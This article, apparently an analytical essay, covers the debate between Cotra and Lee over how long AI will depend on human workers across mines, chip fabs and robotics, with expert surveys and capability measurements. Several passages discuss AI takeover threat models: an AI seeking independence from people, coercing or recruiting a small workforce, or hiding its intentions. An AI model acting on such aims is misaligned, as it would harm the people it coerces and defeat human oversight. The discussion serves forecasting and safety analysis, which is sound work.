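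The remaining tasks are also spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be there. Lee's other examples were logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them.

Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. She expects robots to learn physical jobs in the same way. This is a good reply if dexterity and reliability turn out not to be the main obstacles. If they are, a broadly trained robot would know how to replace a cable but be unable to climb the pole to reach it.

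### Skills and profits in chip factories

To illustrate the role of tacit knowledge, Lee imagined that all the chip workers vanished and the fabs took decades to restart. Cotra answered that companies might already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. If not, she said, the AI might learn quickly enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

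In an earlier conversation with Cotra, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a reason to doubt both. He argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations. That limits how fast it can learn, because data takes time to collect and people may not want the system tested on them while it still makes mistakes. In a chip factory, the mistakes would also ruin wafers. AI could do much of this learning before it reached human level, but only if chipmakers let it into their factories early.

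Whether companies will automate fabs depends partly on money. Lee asked whether a fab would run dramatically faster without people, since otherwise automation would save only a few thousand salaries. Collier and Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs despite the shortage of trained workers, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable and that companies would push for this kind of automation.

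The profit motive for automation is strong at first but would probably fade before every worker was replaced. If a $10 billion fab still needed 50 technicians at $100,000 a year each, their pay would total $5 million a year, or 0.05% of the price of the fab. No company would spend much to replace them, even though the fab would stop without them. It might keep them for years, unless an AI with its own reasons for wanting independence from people was making the decisions.

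### Delivery robots and self-driving cars

Lee bases much of his scepticism on robots he has reported on. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects a mixture of repairs, the cost of human helpers and low profit margins.

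Self-driving cars were slow for a different reason. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%. That meant cutting the failure rate a hundredfold, which takes nearly seven halvings, and nobody knew how long each halving would take. Waymo now has the technology but still needs years to build enough cars and get permission to run them.

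These examples are evidence against expecting a working robot to spread within months. They are weaker evidence against Cotra's view, because making AI chips is more profitable than delivering lunch, and robots in a fab don't need permission to share a road with the public. Human engineers also had to solve Waymo's problems one at a time, whereas Cotra imagines AI that is better at engineering than they are. But AI would also need mines, power lines and railways, which are more like Waymo's streets than like a fab.

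Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who disagree about the speed of change often start from different periods of history. Those who expect slow change look at the last 150 years, when rich economies grew by about 2% a year and even electricity and computers didn't raise the rate. Those who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years, in which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year to 2%. The slow side objects that people always expect a revolution and overlook the obstacles, while the fast side objects that the obstacles, when examined, are never big enough to keep growth at 2%. Lee's rule that physical things take longer than expected is a good reason to add years to Cotra's dates, but it gives no way to decide whether to add five or forty.

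### How many people AI still needs

Cotra thinks weaker milestones, such as a large fall from the tens of millions of people AI needs today, may matter more to governments than self-sufficiency. She asked Lee whether millions of robots and only a few thousand people might one day be enough to keep AI running. He didn't think so, because so many scattered tasks would be left over, and guessed that the number of people needed would stay in the millions or higher. But he thought an AI could run a whole society by directing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them.

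Cotra worries that a small workforce would be much easier for an AI to coerce or recruit. A few thousand people could live on one guarded site, but an AI that depended on tens of millions of people in dozens of countries would have to govern much of the world or keep its intentions secret.

Their skills also matter. If the last thousand were all lithography engineers, they could bargain with the AI or refuse to work, and it would struggle to replace them. Almost anyone could replace them if they only carried boxes. A useful count would therefore include how long it takes to train a replacement. It would also measure how many people are needed to run a fixed number of AIs, since growth in the industry can hide progress in automation.

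A takeover may become a danger while AI still needs a very large number of people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6–12 months. That is years before Cotra expects self-sufficiency, so an AI that took over that soon would have to keep people working. In her January post, Cotra suggested watching for AI trying to become less dependent on people, because an AI that tried to take over in 2026 would also be trying to do this, and somebody might notice.

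### What expert surveys add

Surveys of AI researchers give dates between Cotra's and Lee's, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. According to *Career decisions if you take AGI seriously*, the respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

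The surveyed researchers also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their median answer was 2116, 69 years after their median answer for every task. The gap is a poor estimate of how long people will still be needed after human-level AI, because "every task" already includes physical tasks, and both questions were about what machines could do, not what companies would install. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the two dates should be nearly the same. The researchers probably pictured something more demanding when they thought about whole jobs.

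Cotra saw a similar inconsistency on a conference panel about the future of AI. About seven of the ten panellists expected AI that could do everything people can do by 2030. Eight of the ten then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they said AGI was a vague term.

The survey is also three years old, and its participants have tended to expect AI advances later than they came. The 2022 group expected AI to write simple Python code in 2027, but it could by 2023. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* describes, may be more useful. It asks 100–200 experts, economists and skilled forecasters for detailed near-term predictions, which are easier to check and harder to misread.

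### Is AI research ahead of schedule?

Cotra's research milestones may arrive early. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take people. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives lengths for leading models of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. In January 2026 Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledged that by early March this already looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. She then thought that 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable.

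In August she checked her other predictions for the year in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecast, but practical organising was only about on schedule, and AI was still nowhere near being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

Greenblatt attributes this kind of gap to how easily AI can check its own work. If it can write and easily run a set of tests, it can keep correcting its mistakes until the program works. In his trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects of this kind. On an AI research task that called for good ideas, it made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. Redwood Research also reports that AI's judgement is improving considerably more slowly than its general ability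 to carry out tasks.

AI can't quickly check most of the work involved in production. A chip engineer may have to wait months to see whether a new setting has led to fewer faulty chips, and a bad repair to a turbine may not show until the turbine fails. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by letting AI manage a real café and a shop, including the staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

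If research speeds up and production doesn't, AI will depend on people for longer after it becomes very capable. If research parity came in early 2028, two years ahead of Cotra's median, and production parity still came in mid-2032, the gap between them would grow from two and a half years to four and a half. Greenblatt expects the opposite, because whatever brings research parity early would probably also speed up what follows. That seems right for further cognitive progress, but less so for robot factories, which would have had two fewer years to expand.

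Better measurements would help. Trials of how much AI speeds up programmers have had mixed results so far. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. Somebody could rate the tasks in mines, power stations and fabs the same way, which would produce something close to the map of the production stack that Cotra wants.

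### What would change their minds

Collier asked what each of them would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra would expect self-sufficiency to take longer if:

- general-purpose robots, such as those Google DeepMind has demonstrated, stopped improving
- automation, by any kind of robot, didn't spread through more of the production stack

Cotra also wants to know why robots don't have better hands. If someone could build an excellent one for $100 million, the problem is mostly cost, which tends to fall as production rises. A wait as long as Lee expects becomes more plausible if nobody knows how to build one at any price.

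Lee would expect it sooner if:

- the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if they weren't very impressive
- they became cheaper, more capable and easier to repair faster than he expects
- companies used them as direct replacements for a growing share of workers, in which case he could imagine full automation after a decade or so

If specialised robots took over most of the stack but humanoids remained rare, Cotra would see this as a sign that the number of people AI needs was falling as she predicted, and Lee as a sign that people were still essential for the last 1%.

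None of these signs would give much warning of self-copying biological machines, which Cotra considers a separate route and finds hard to rule out.

Shipments of humanoid robots are on course to roughly triple in 2026. Lee said a rapid rise would prove him wrong, but Epoch AI points out that most buyers still want the robots for research or marketing, so sales are weak evidence of whether the robots can replace workers. A better test of Lee's view would be how many of the robots sold to factories in 2026 are still working there in 2028, and how much it cost to keep them running.
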